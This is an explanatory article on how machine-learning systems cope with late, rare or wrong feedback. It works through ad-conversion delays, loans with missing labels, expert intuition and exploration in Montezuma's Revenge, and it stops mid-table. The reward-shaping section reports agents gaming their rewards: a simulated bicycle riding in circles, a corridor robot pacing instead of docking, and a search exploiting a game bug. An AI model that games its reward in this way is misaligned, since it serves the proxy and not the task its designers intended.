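# Learning from late, rare or inaccurate feedback: how reliable deployed systems are

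## Late, rare and wrong feedback, and what it does to learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules written by a programmer. To improve, the program needs feedback on whether its outputs were right or its actions turned out well. In a textbook exercise, the feedback is immediate, covers every case and is correct. Deployed systems seldom get feedback this good. A shop may learn of a sale days after it showed the advertisement. A hospital's records contain what the doctors ordered, which may differ from what the patients had. A car can drive for years without having the kind of accident that its designers most want it to avoid. The damage depends on what is wrong with the feedback and on how the program uses it.

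### Labels and rewards

In supervised learning, engineers collect examples and give each a label, which is the recorded answer. A spam filter, for example, might keep a weight for every word, add up the weights of the words in a message and turn the sum into a probability that the message is spam. Suppose that, partway through training, the filter gives a message labelled "spam" a probability of 0.3. That label counts as 1, so the error is 0.7. The training program raises the weight of each word in the message by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, which is 0.07, and moves on to the next message. After many thousands of such steps, the weights settle at values that reproduce the labels about as well as the filter can. The program uses the label whether or not it is correct, so if somebody had labelled this message "not spam" by mistake, the same step would have lowered the weights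 by 0.03.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks for which nobody can write down the right answer to each step in advance. The system tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, which training teaches it to increase. For example, a small robot might start at one end of a corridor ten squares long, with a charging dock on the last square. At each step it can move left or right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Nobody tells the robot which steps are correct, so it has to learn from the rewards to move towards the dock. The rule it learns, which gives an action for every square, is called its policy.

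Strictly speaking, training increases the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. Most methods discount that sum by multiplying in a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of waiting:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. In a task that never ends, the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, but with discounting at γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100. Discounting also gives distant rewards little weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its value, or about 0.7%. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this to 61%, but the return then includes chance events over a much longer stretch and is harder to estimate.

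### Delay, rarity and error

A bank that makes three-year loans has to wait three years to learn how all the loans from a given month turned out. If it trains its scoring program only on loans that have reached the end of their term, the program reflects the borrowers and the economy of three years ago. If it adds last year's loans and counts everyone who has not yet defaulted as a good borrower, the program underestimates the risk. For example, if 6 borrowers in 100 eventually default, two in each year, a program trained only on one-year-old loans will put the risk at 2%.

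In reinforcement learning, the delay falls within a single attempt, between an action and the reward it leads to. A common method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate of the return for each square of the corridor and moves it towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next square. All the estimates start at zero. If the robot always walks straight to the dock, the first run raises only the estimate for the square beside the dock, the second run also raises the estimate for the square before that, and the estimate for the starting square doesn't change until the ninth run. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, that first change is one billionth. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally, in *RUDDER*, that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps of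 delay.

Monte Carlo learning avoids the relay by waiting until the attempt is over and using the whole return for every step. But each action then gets credit or blame for the effects of luck and later actions, which take many attempts to average out. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called credit assignment. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict the final return from the sequence of actions, then giving the reward at the steps where the prediction changes. They proved that redistributing the reward this way doesn't change the best policy.

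Rare feedback is a different problem from late feedback, though the two often occur in the same tasks. Loans, for example, produce plenty of outcomes, but years late. When outcomes are rare, a program has too few examples to learn from. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases appears about 100 times in a million records, and a program that never predicts it is right 99.99% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent problem is a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere. If success requires twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, a system that acts at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it does, every attempt earns zero reward, so the system has no basis for preferring one choice to another.

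The effect of wrong feedback depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors slow learning. If a clerk flips one spam label in ten regardless of what the message contains, the correct labels for every word still outnumber the wrong ones, so the filter's weights tend to end up pointing the right way, but only after more messages. Systematic errors teach the filter the wrong thing. If the clerk marks every newsletter as spam, a million more messages from the same clerk will only make the filter better at catching newsletters. Systematic errors often come from a proxy label, something easy to record that stands in for what one wants to know, such as a treatment order used in place of a disease.

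Testing does not reliably expose these problems. Engineers check a system on examples kept out of training, but those examples normally come from the same hospital and the same months as the training data, and were labelled by the same clerk. A spam filter that has learned to catch newsletters will pass a test in which newsletters are labelled "spam". Even with perfect labels, a test result holds only for cases like those in the test. A difference between the cases a system trained on and those it handles in use is called distribution shift. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, a bank opens branches in another region or spammers change their vocabulary, while the system's weights stay the same. Late labels make the problem worse because more can change before they arrive.

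### Measuring an alarm on 1,000 patients

The share of right answers is a poor measure for rare conditions, as the fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases shows. Medicine has better measures. Suppose an alarm program checks 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease it is meant to detect.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
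| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the program flags, is 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, is 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alarms are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity. The program is right about 895 of the 1,000 patients. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 950, even though it would miss every true case.

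Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, the program flags 8 of the 10 along with 99 healthy people, and the share of correct alarms falls to 7.5%. A hospital that buys the program because of another hospital's figure can therefore get a much lower share of correct alarms if the disease is rarer among its own patients, even though the program works as well as before.

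Most such programs produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also sets off more false alarms among healthy ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In 34,200 of them only the sick patient set off the alarm, so the order is right. In 950 only the healthy patient did, so the order is wrong. In the remaining pairs both patients fall on the same side of the threshold, and the order depends on their exact scores. The AUROC of this program therefore lies between 0.72 and 0.98. It would stay the same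 if the disease became five times rarer, so it is useful for comparing programs but a poor guide to how many false alarms a ward will get.

All of these measures depend on knowing which 50 patients have the disease. The reference standard is the procedure whose result is treated as the truth. It may be a laboratory test or a later event, but very often it is expert opinion.

### How experts learn, and when they do not

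Experts also owe their skill to feedback. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), an influential account of when experts acquire skill, gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the professional must have had the chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement failed, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition worked.

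Their favourable examples include nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. There are early signs to detect, and an infected infant will soon show obvious symptoms. Picking stocks is the opposite case, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting looks equally hopeless. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler link the two conditions, saying that experience can supply accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

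Physicians, nurses and auditors show real skill in some of their tasks and little in others. Psychotherapists may get ample confirmation of their short-term judgements, while the feedback on their long-term failures is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Therapists' confidence is no guide to which tasks they are skilled at. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

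Feedback can also be prompt, plentiful and misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and abundant and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. His standard example of a wicked environment is that of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt his patients' tongues and predicted that they would fall ill, and he was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next.

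*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who hires on the basis of a test. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the people hired get excellent mentors, their good results partly reflect the mentoring and make the test look better than it is. If the local university lowers its admission standards, the applicants change and the manager may not notice.

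Each of these has a counterpart in machine learning. For instance, the bank's records contain no repayments from people to whom it refused a loan, and the change in applicants amounts to distribution shift. Hogarth and colleagues caution that predictions can be worse in a kind environment with a lot of random noise than in a mildly wicked one. This applies to programs as much as to managers. A kind environment makes accurate judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it. But where the mismatch is systematic, collecting more of the same experience may not help.

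Psychologists have been checking the accuracy of experts' predictions since the 1950s. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining the facts about a case. In clinical prediction, a person thinks them over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the answer. In a 1954 book, Meehl had reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two, covering outcomes from success at college to violence. The statistical models predicted more accurately in almost every one, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

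The larger and more cautious tally, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Of the 136 studies it analysed, 65 showed no difference, 63 favoured the mechanical method and only 8 favoured the clinicians.

Much of the gap comes from human inconsistency. People who see the same file twice often reach different conclusions, whereas an equation always gives the same answer. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to sort patients into psychotic and neurotic from their personality-test profiles. He then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgements and compared the two on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein describe this study but reject the conclusion that experts are inept. The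 tasks in these comparisons mostly offered weak and noisy cues, and the equations were often wrong too, though less often than the experts. An equation also needs, among other things, a reliable outcome to predict, a body of similar cases and stable conditions. These are requirements for the feedback, and neither a program trained on bad labels nor a badly taught clinician has feedback that meets them.

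These studies date from 2000 or earlier and concern fairly simple formulas, so they don't show how a modern program compares with a radiologist, but their design is still useful. The researchers could score clinicians and equations alike because the outcome, such as a suicide attempt or a college grade, was not itself the clinician's opinion. Where expert opinion is the reference standard, a program that disagrees with the expert counts as wrong even when the expert is mistaken, and no program can score higher than the expert. Researchers who want to know whether a program is as accurate as experts therefore have to measure the experts' own errors against a standard that does not come from them.

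## Advertising: purchases reported days after the click

When somebody opens a web page, an advertising company must choose which advertisement to show before the page finishes loading. Under many contracts, the advertiser pays only if a person who clicks then buys something, so the company has to estimate how likely that is. If the company earns $20 from a sale and 10% of clicks lead to one, a click is worth $2 on average. If its model estimates the chance at 4%, the company will value the same click at 80 cents and may show a less profitable advertisement instead. The industry calls the purchase, or any other action the advertiser pays for, a conversion.

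Campaigns start and stop and tastes change with the season, so companies retrain these models daily or even hourly. The labels arrive much more slowly. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) reports the delays in a public set of clicks from Criteo, an advertising company. About 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks.

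When a click has no recorded purchase, the person may never buy or may simply not have bought yet, and the records look the same in both cases. Labelling all such clicks as negatives makes the estimated purchase rates too low, as happened with the estimates for the bank's one-year-old loans. The effect is largest for new campaigns, because all their clicks are recent.

### A model of the delay

Olivier Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed training two models together. One estimates p(x), the chance that a click with features x will ever lead to a purchase. The other estimates how long the purchase takes if it comes. It assumes an exponential delay, which means that an eventual buyer who has not bought yet is as likely to buy in the next hour as in any earlier one. With a rate λ(x), the average delay is 1/λ(x), and the share of eventual buyers who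 have bought by the time a click is e days old is 1 − exp(−λ(x)e). Multiplying by the chance that the person is a buyer at all gives the chance of having seen a purchase:

P(purchase seen by age e) = p(x) · (1 − exp(−λ(x)e))

The probability of having seen no purchase is 1 − p(x) + p(x)·exp(−λ(x)e), where 1 − p(x) is the probability that the person will never buy and p(x)·exp(−λ(x)e) is the probability that they will buy later.

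Suppose that 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and that the average delay is two days, so λ is 0.5 per day. Of 1,000 clicks made a day ago, 100 will end in a purchase, but only 39 have done so, which makes the naive estimate 3.9%. Of the other 961 clicks, 61 will still lead to a purchase, so a click that looks like a negative now has a 6.3% chance of becoming a positive.

| Age of the clicks | Purchases seen so far (naive estimate) | Chance that a click without a purchase will still lead to one |
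|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 1 day | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 7 days | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| 14 days | 9.99% | 0.01% |

For each purchase that came after a delay d, the training program adds log p(x) + log λ(x) − λ(x)d to a running total. For each click of age e with no purchase, it adds log(1 − p(x) + p(x)·exp(−λ(x)e)). It then adjusts the weights of both models to maximize the total. Just after a click, exp(−λ(x)e) is close to 1, so the second expression is close to log 1, or zero, whatever the value of p(x), and the click has almost no effect on the weights. Weeks later, the expression is close to log(1 − p(x)), which is what an ordinary negative contributes. When training ends, the company keeps the purchase model and discards the delay model.

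The purchase dates are essential because only the observed delays between click and purchase can distinguish slow buyers from rare ones. A count of 3.9% after one day is equally consistent with a 10% chance of purchase and an average delay of two days, or a 5% chance and an average delay of under 16 hours.

Real delays don't follow a single exponential curve. In Criteo's data, 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click and half took more than a day. If a single exponential curve matched that first hour, only about 2 in 10,000 conversions would take more than a day. Chapelle's model can account for some of this difference because λ(x) varies from click to click, and a mixture of fast and slow buyers has a longer tail than a single exponential with the same average delay. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) dropped the exponential assumption in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion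 Rate Prediction*.

Chapelle reported delays of up to a month and found the model effective on real traffic logs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) reran the method on Criteo's public data in *TWICE* and found a modest gain. A model that labels each click after an hour and never corrects the label had an AUROC of 0.8353. An ideal model trained on the final outcomes, which no company could have had in time, had an AUROC of 0.8426. Chapelle's method reached 0.8366, about a sixth of the way from the first to the second.

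The whole gap looks small partly because AUROC would not change if every estimate were too low by the same factor. A company that bids for advertising space needs accurate probabilities, so the uncorrected labels do it more harm than you would expect from the gap in AUROC.

### Waiting, modelling or reweighting

The simplest remedy is to wait a fixed time before labelling a click. In the example, waiting a week raises the naive estimate from 3.9% to 9.7%, but the model then learns only from clicks that are at least a week old. On Criteo's data, even a two-week wait would label 13% of buyers as non-buyers. Waiting is at least an option in advertising, whereas a breast-screening programme may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

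In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) at Twitter measured this trade-off on a related task with shorter delays, predicting whether a user would click on a video advertisement. They say that in Twitter's internal results even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging. They scored each model by how much lower its log loss, a measure of prediction error that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was than that of a model that always predicts the average click rate. The reduction was 8.0% with a one-hour wait for labels and 11.2% with a nine-hour wait. A third model, which did not wait but corrected for the missing clicks, reached 11.5%.

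Chapelle's delay model also lets a company use fresh clicks, but it requires extra computing and storage. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) point out in *Display advertising* that fitting it is slow, because the function it maximises can have several peaks and no formula gives the maximum. They proposed fitting the naive model, which is quick, and then correcting its bias with an estimate of the delays. The delay model also needs repeated snapshots of clicks that don't yet have a label, which Ktena and colleagues considered too demanding for a system that trains continuously.

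Their own method enters every example as a negative immediately. If the click (or, for another company, the purchase) comes later, the program enters the same example again as a positive. With a true rate of 10%, a thousand examples eventually produce 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, so positives make up 100 of 1,100 entries, or 9.1%. In general, a true rate of p produces a positive share of b = p/(1 + p). The program can correct for this by applying the inverse formula, p = b/(1 − b), to the model's output. Alternatively, it can give each positive a weight of 1 + p and each negative a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p), using the model's current estimate in place of the unknown p. In the example, the positives then have a total weight of 110 and the negatives 990, which restores the 10% rate.

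This method needs no model of the delay, but it corrects only for the duplicates and assumes that the late positives have arrived. In a new campaign with 1,000 day-old clicks and 39 purchases so far, b is 39/1,039 and the formula returns 3.9%, the same as the naive estimate. The method suits Twitter's task, where delays run from minutes to about a day, better than purchases that take weeks. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the false negatives always reach the model before the positives, and suggest time-dependent weights as a next step. Yasui and Fujita also used weights, chosen to correct for the difference between the labels available at training time and the final ones. They report that their method beat an existing one on stored data and in live use.

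In Twitter's live test, the two corrections raised revenue per thousand advertising requests by 55% and 54% over the same network trained without any correction. With that baseline, the figures are weak evidence of the gain over another effective method. The test also ran for a week on 1% of traffic and ignored advertisers' budgets. Another correction did well on stored data, but its training broke down within two days of live use.

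### Recent systems

Newer methods try to use late purchases without retraining on everything. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, estimate how much a late purchase would have changed the model's weights, then adjust them by that amount. They tested this on benchmark data. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses a harder target, purchases that the buyer does not later return for a refund, so a positive label can also turn out to be wrong. Its tests replay stored data as a simulated stream.

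Li and colleagues tested their system live at Kwai, a video app owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou. The system trains its purchase model on each click once, after a short wait (an hour in most of the experiments on stored data). It multiplies the estimated chance of a purchase within 30 days by the share of purchases normally reported during the wait, then compares the product with the label, which records whether a purchase was reported in that time. If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase and 30% of those purchases are reported within the hour, about 3% of the labels should be positive. The system uses purchases reported later only to train its estimate of the delay.

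That estimate must itself be corrected for changes in the number of clicks. Suppose a campaign gets 1,000 clicks a day for a week and then 10,000 in one day. Most purchases on the busy day may follow clicks from that same day, so delays will look shorter even though buyers behave as before. The system corrects for this by calculating how many conversions to expect from clicks of each age. On Criteo's data, it closed 82% of the AUROC gap, compared with a sixth for Chapelle's method.

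The live test covered 10% of Kwai's advertising traffic for eight days, and the engineers waited until the 30-day window had closed for every click before counting. By Kwai's own figures, revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and the new model predicted 99 conversions for every 100 that happened, compared with 96 for the old one. The gains are far smaller than Twitter's 55%, but Kwai's old model already reweighted its labels, so the test is a better guide to how much a further refinement helps. Kwai has since moved all its traffic to the new system.

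### What delay costs in theory

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, asked how much harm delay does in general. They measured it by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Delay adds to the regret when outcomes are random draws from a stable source, and multiplies it when an adversary may choose the outcomes. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the orders of growth for a standard learning method over T rounds with a delay of τ rounds:

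random outcomes: √T + τ
adversarial outcomes: √(τT)

Without delay, regret over T rounds would grow as √T in both the random and the adversarial case. Over 10,000 rounds, a delay of τ = 100 rounds raises regret from 100 to 200 in the random case and to 1,000 in the adversarial one, ignoring constant factors. With random outcomes, the learner is 100 rounds behind, but what it learns late is still true. An adversary can keep the outcomes the same for 100 rounds and then change them just as the learner finds out what they were. The learner then faces T/τ separate decisions, each counting τ times as much, so its regret grows as τ·√(T/τ) = √(τT).

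Advertising falls somewhere in between. Individual buyers behave much like random draws, but campaigns and competitors change, and the faster they change, the less useful a month-old label is.

### Lending: labels that never arrive

An advertiser that waits long enough gets nearly all its labels. A lender doesn't, because it learns whether a person repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If a(x) is the chance that the lender approves an applicant, and approval depends only on the recorded features x, the chance of having seen a default after time e becomes:

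P(default seen by time e) = a(x) · p(x) · (1 − exp(−λ(x)e))

Here p(x) is the chance that the applicant would default if given the loan. The last factor approaches 1 over time, but a(x) does not change, and a(x) is zero for applicants the lender always rejects.

Applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, show how large the gap can be. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 of them in the company's public files, excluding loans without a final outcome. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. If it had approved everyone, the default rate would have been 2% if none of the rejected applicants had defaulted and 89% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but waiting longer will not narrow the range.

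A lender could extrapolate from approved applicants to rejected ones with similar records. But the loan officer may have rejected people for reasons that aren't in the records. If so, the rejected applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar records. Hospital records have a similar weakness when a label depends on what a doctor chose to do.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) concluded that lenders have to allow for the missing labels of unfunded applicants in evaluation as well as in training. It studied personal loans at CommBank, an Australian bank, where the label was default within five months. The researchers generated artificial outcomes for all applicants but trained the models as if only funded applicants' outcomes were known. They then scored the models on all applicants and on the funded ones alone.

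One partial remedy uses disagreement between loan officers. If applications are assigned to officers at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict one would have refused, and their repayments provide information about applicants who were refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tried this on 10,459 approved home loans with ten simulated officers. The method can't supply labels for applicants whom every officer would reject.

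The direct way to learn whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to them. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes an online lender that normally approved 37% of first applications but accepted all of them for three weeks. This gave the researchers repayment records for people the lender would otherwise have refused. The lender bore the losses when those people didn't repay, and it still had to wait for the loans to fall due.

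## Montezuma's Revenge: a game that almost never gives a reward

The online lender filled in its missing labels by approving everyone for three weeks, and it paid for the bad loans. A program learning a video game can try any action without losing money. But in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game for the Atari 2600, this helps a beginner little, because almost nothing a beginner does earns a point.

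The first points come from a golden key in the opening room. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump clear of an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach it. Falling from a platform or touching the enemy, a rolling skull, is fatal. The first level has 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that to finish the level, a player must visit at least 15 of them, collect three of the four keys and save two of those three until near the end.

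The game became a standard test after DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, failed at it. DQN is a neural network that looks at the screen and estimates the return from each joystick action. The game-playing program, usually called an agent, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares DQN's scores with those of a professional human player. At Breakout, where the ball hits a brick every few seconds, DQN averaged 401 points and the human 32. At Montezuma's Revenge, the human averaged 4,367 points and DQN scored 0, the same as random play. A version of DQN that learned from 100 copies of the game at once averaged 4. (Later papers mostly use a human score of 4,753, which appears in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).)

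*Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, another standard method, still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The trained agent tended to die almost immediately.

### The arithmetic of blind search

If an agent must make k specific choices in a row to get a reward, and picks each one at random from n actions, it succeeds with probability n⁻ᵏ. With two actions and three choices, the probability is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. The Atari joystick and button give 18 actions.

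| Choices needed (k) | 2 actions | 4 actions | 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 18 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 324 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 5,832 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.6 trillion |

The key is easier to reach in the real game than the formula implies, because many slightly different sequences lead to it. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) split the route into five hurdles and multiplied the chances of getting past each one to estimate about one reward per half a million random steps. That leaves the network very little to learn from. After the key, even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards.

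### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for seeing something new. Training then increases the sum of the game's reward and this bonus, which might be 1/√n for the nth visit to a situation. The first visit earns 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. As the agent keeps visiting the top of the first room, the bonus there falls below the bonus for reaching the bottom, so the agent is rewarded for moving on long before it finds the key.

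Counting visits works in a small maze, but an Atari screen rarely repeats exactly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore used pseudo-counts derived from a model of how likely each screen is. A new screen that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count. The method found about half of the rooms on the first level, and Salimans and Chen list its score as 6,600.

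In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a simpler measure of novelty. They fed each screen to a neural network with random weights that never change. Its output is meaningless but always the same for a given screen. A second network learns to predict this output by training on the screens the agent has visited. Its prediction error is larger for new screens than for familiar ones, and this error serves as the bonus.

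Earlier methods rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next screen. An agent trained that way could get stuck watching a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. The random network avoids this problem because its output depends only on the current screen. However, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, point out that screens with a lot of random variation can continue to register as new.

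Burda and colleagues' agents found more than half of the rooms with the bonus alone. With both the bonus and the game score as rewards, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Most runs took 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of play. Mhammedi and Cohan report an average score of 8,152 for the method.

Burda and colleagues achieved part of this success by letting the bonus carry on into the next game. Normally the return stops at "game over", so an agent learns to avoid risky jumps. With the change, an agent that died lost only the time it took to play its way back, and it found more rooms as a result.

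*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) says that most bonus-based methods still fail to score at all in this game. Its own method made progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

An engineer who knows the game can also place rewards along the route, a technique called reward shaping. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* rewarded its agent for reaching hand-picked spots in the first room. An agent trained this way may learn to collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. In 1998, researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, earning the reward again on every lap.

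For example, suppose the designer of the robot in the ten-square corridor adds a reward of 0.1 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the dock from the first square has a return of about 1.8, including the 1 for docking. Pacing back and forth between two squares forever has a return of about 5.0, so the best policy is now never to dock.

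Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says roughly how promising it is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The last term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, and in an endless task discounting shrinks it to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

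Suppose each corridor square has a potential of a tenth of its number, except the dock, where the potential is zero. A step from square 4 to square 5 then gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095, and the step back gives −0.104. The robot gets an immediate reward for moving right but no longer gains from pacing back and forth.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of shaping, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. A novelty bonus is not guaranteed to keep the best policy the same, because it depends on what the agent has seen before, but the bonus fades as the game becomes familiar.

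The guarantee doesn't make learning fast. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential has the same effect as using that potential for the agent's initial estimates of the return. How much shaping helps depends on how good the designer's guesses are. Engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robotics have used simpler shaping despite the risk.

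### Starting beside the key

Salimans and Chen used a human's knowledge differently. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording, where a few right moves were enough for a reward. Once at least 20% of the attempts matched the human's score from that point on, the program moved the starting point a little earlier. Eventually the agent was playing from the beginning.

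At each stage, the agent only has to discover a short new stretch, because it can already play the rest. For a chain of k choices, the effort grows roughly as k² instead of exponentially. Twenty choices with two options each take on the order of 400 steps rather than a million.

The agent scored 74,500, more than the score in the recording, after training on about 50 billion frames. That is about 26 years of play, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. Other researchers trained agents to imitate people directly. The best of these agents learned from YouTube videos and scored 41,098.

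All these scores need a large qualification because the original game contains no chance, so an agent can do well by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. Researchers now test with "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. Salimans and Chen's agent scored about 10,000 points under that test, down from 74,500.

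### Go-Explore: save, return, explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that novelty bonuses have two weaknesses. An agent can use up the bonus near one doorway, wander off and forget that the doorway led anywhere. It may also fail to get back to a promising place, because it keeps trying random moves on the way. Their method, Go-Explore, deals with both by keeping an archive of places it has reached:

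1. Pick a saved state from the archive, preferring promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring the emulator, the program that imitates the console, to exactly that moment.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Shrink each new screen to a coarse image, so that similar screens count as one place. If the place is new, or the route to it is better than the old one, save it.

Go-Explore's search produces a list of moves rather than a policy, and the list would fail as soon as the game repeated the previous move instead of making the next one. A second stage therefore trains an agent with these random repeats, called sticky actions, switched on. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward method, with the best routes from the search as demonstrations.

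The resulting agents averaged 43,791 points when places were defined by shrunken screens. When Ecoffet and colleagues instead defined places by the room, the explorer's position, the level and the keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. A time limit of 400,000 frames limited the agents' scores, and without it one of them frequently passed 40 million.

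Mhammedi and Cohan replaced the archive with many games run at once. Each game makes random moves for a few steps. Any game that loses a life restarts from a copy of the surviving game with the highest score, or the most novel screen if scores are tied. If every game loses a life, they go back to earlier saved points. After 400 million frames, or 77 days of play, the search had found routes worth 98,249 points on average. Agents trained on those routes averaged 196,312 points, though the training took far more play than the search. The researchers had to add a rule to stop the search from exploiting a previously unknown bug in the game.

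The table compares the methods under sticky actions. It includes MEME and BYOL-Hindsight, two strong recent methods that use novelty bonuses.

| Method | Average score | Restores saved states during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | No |
| MEME | 9,429 | No |
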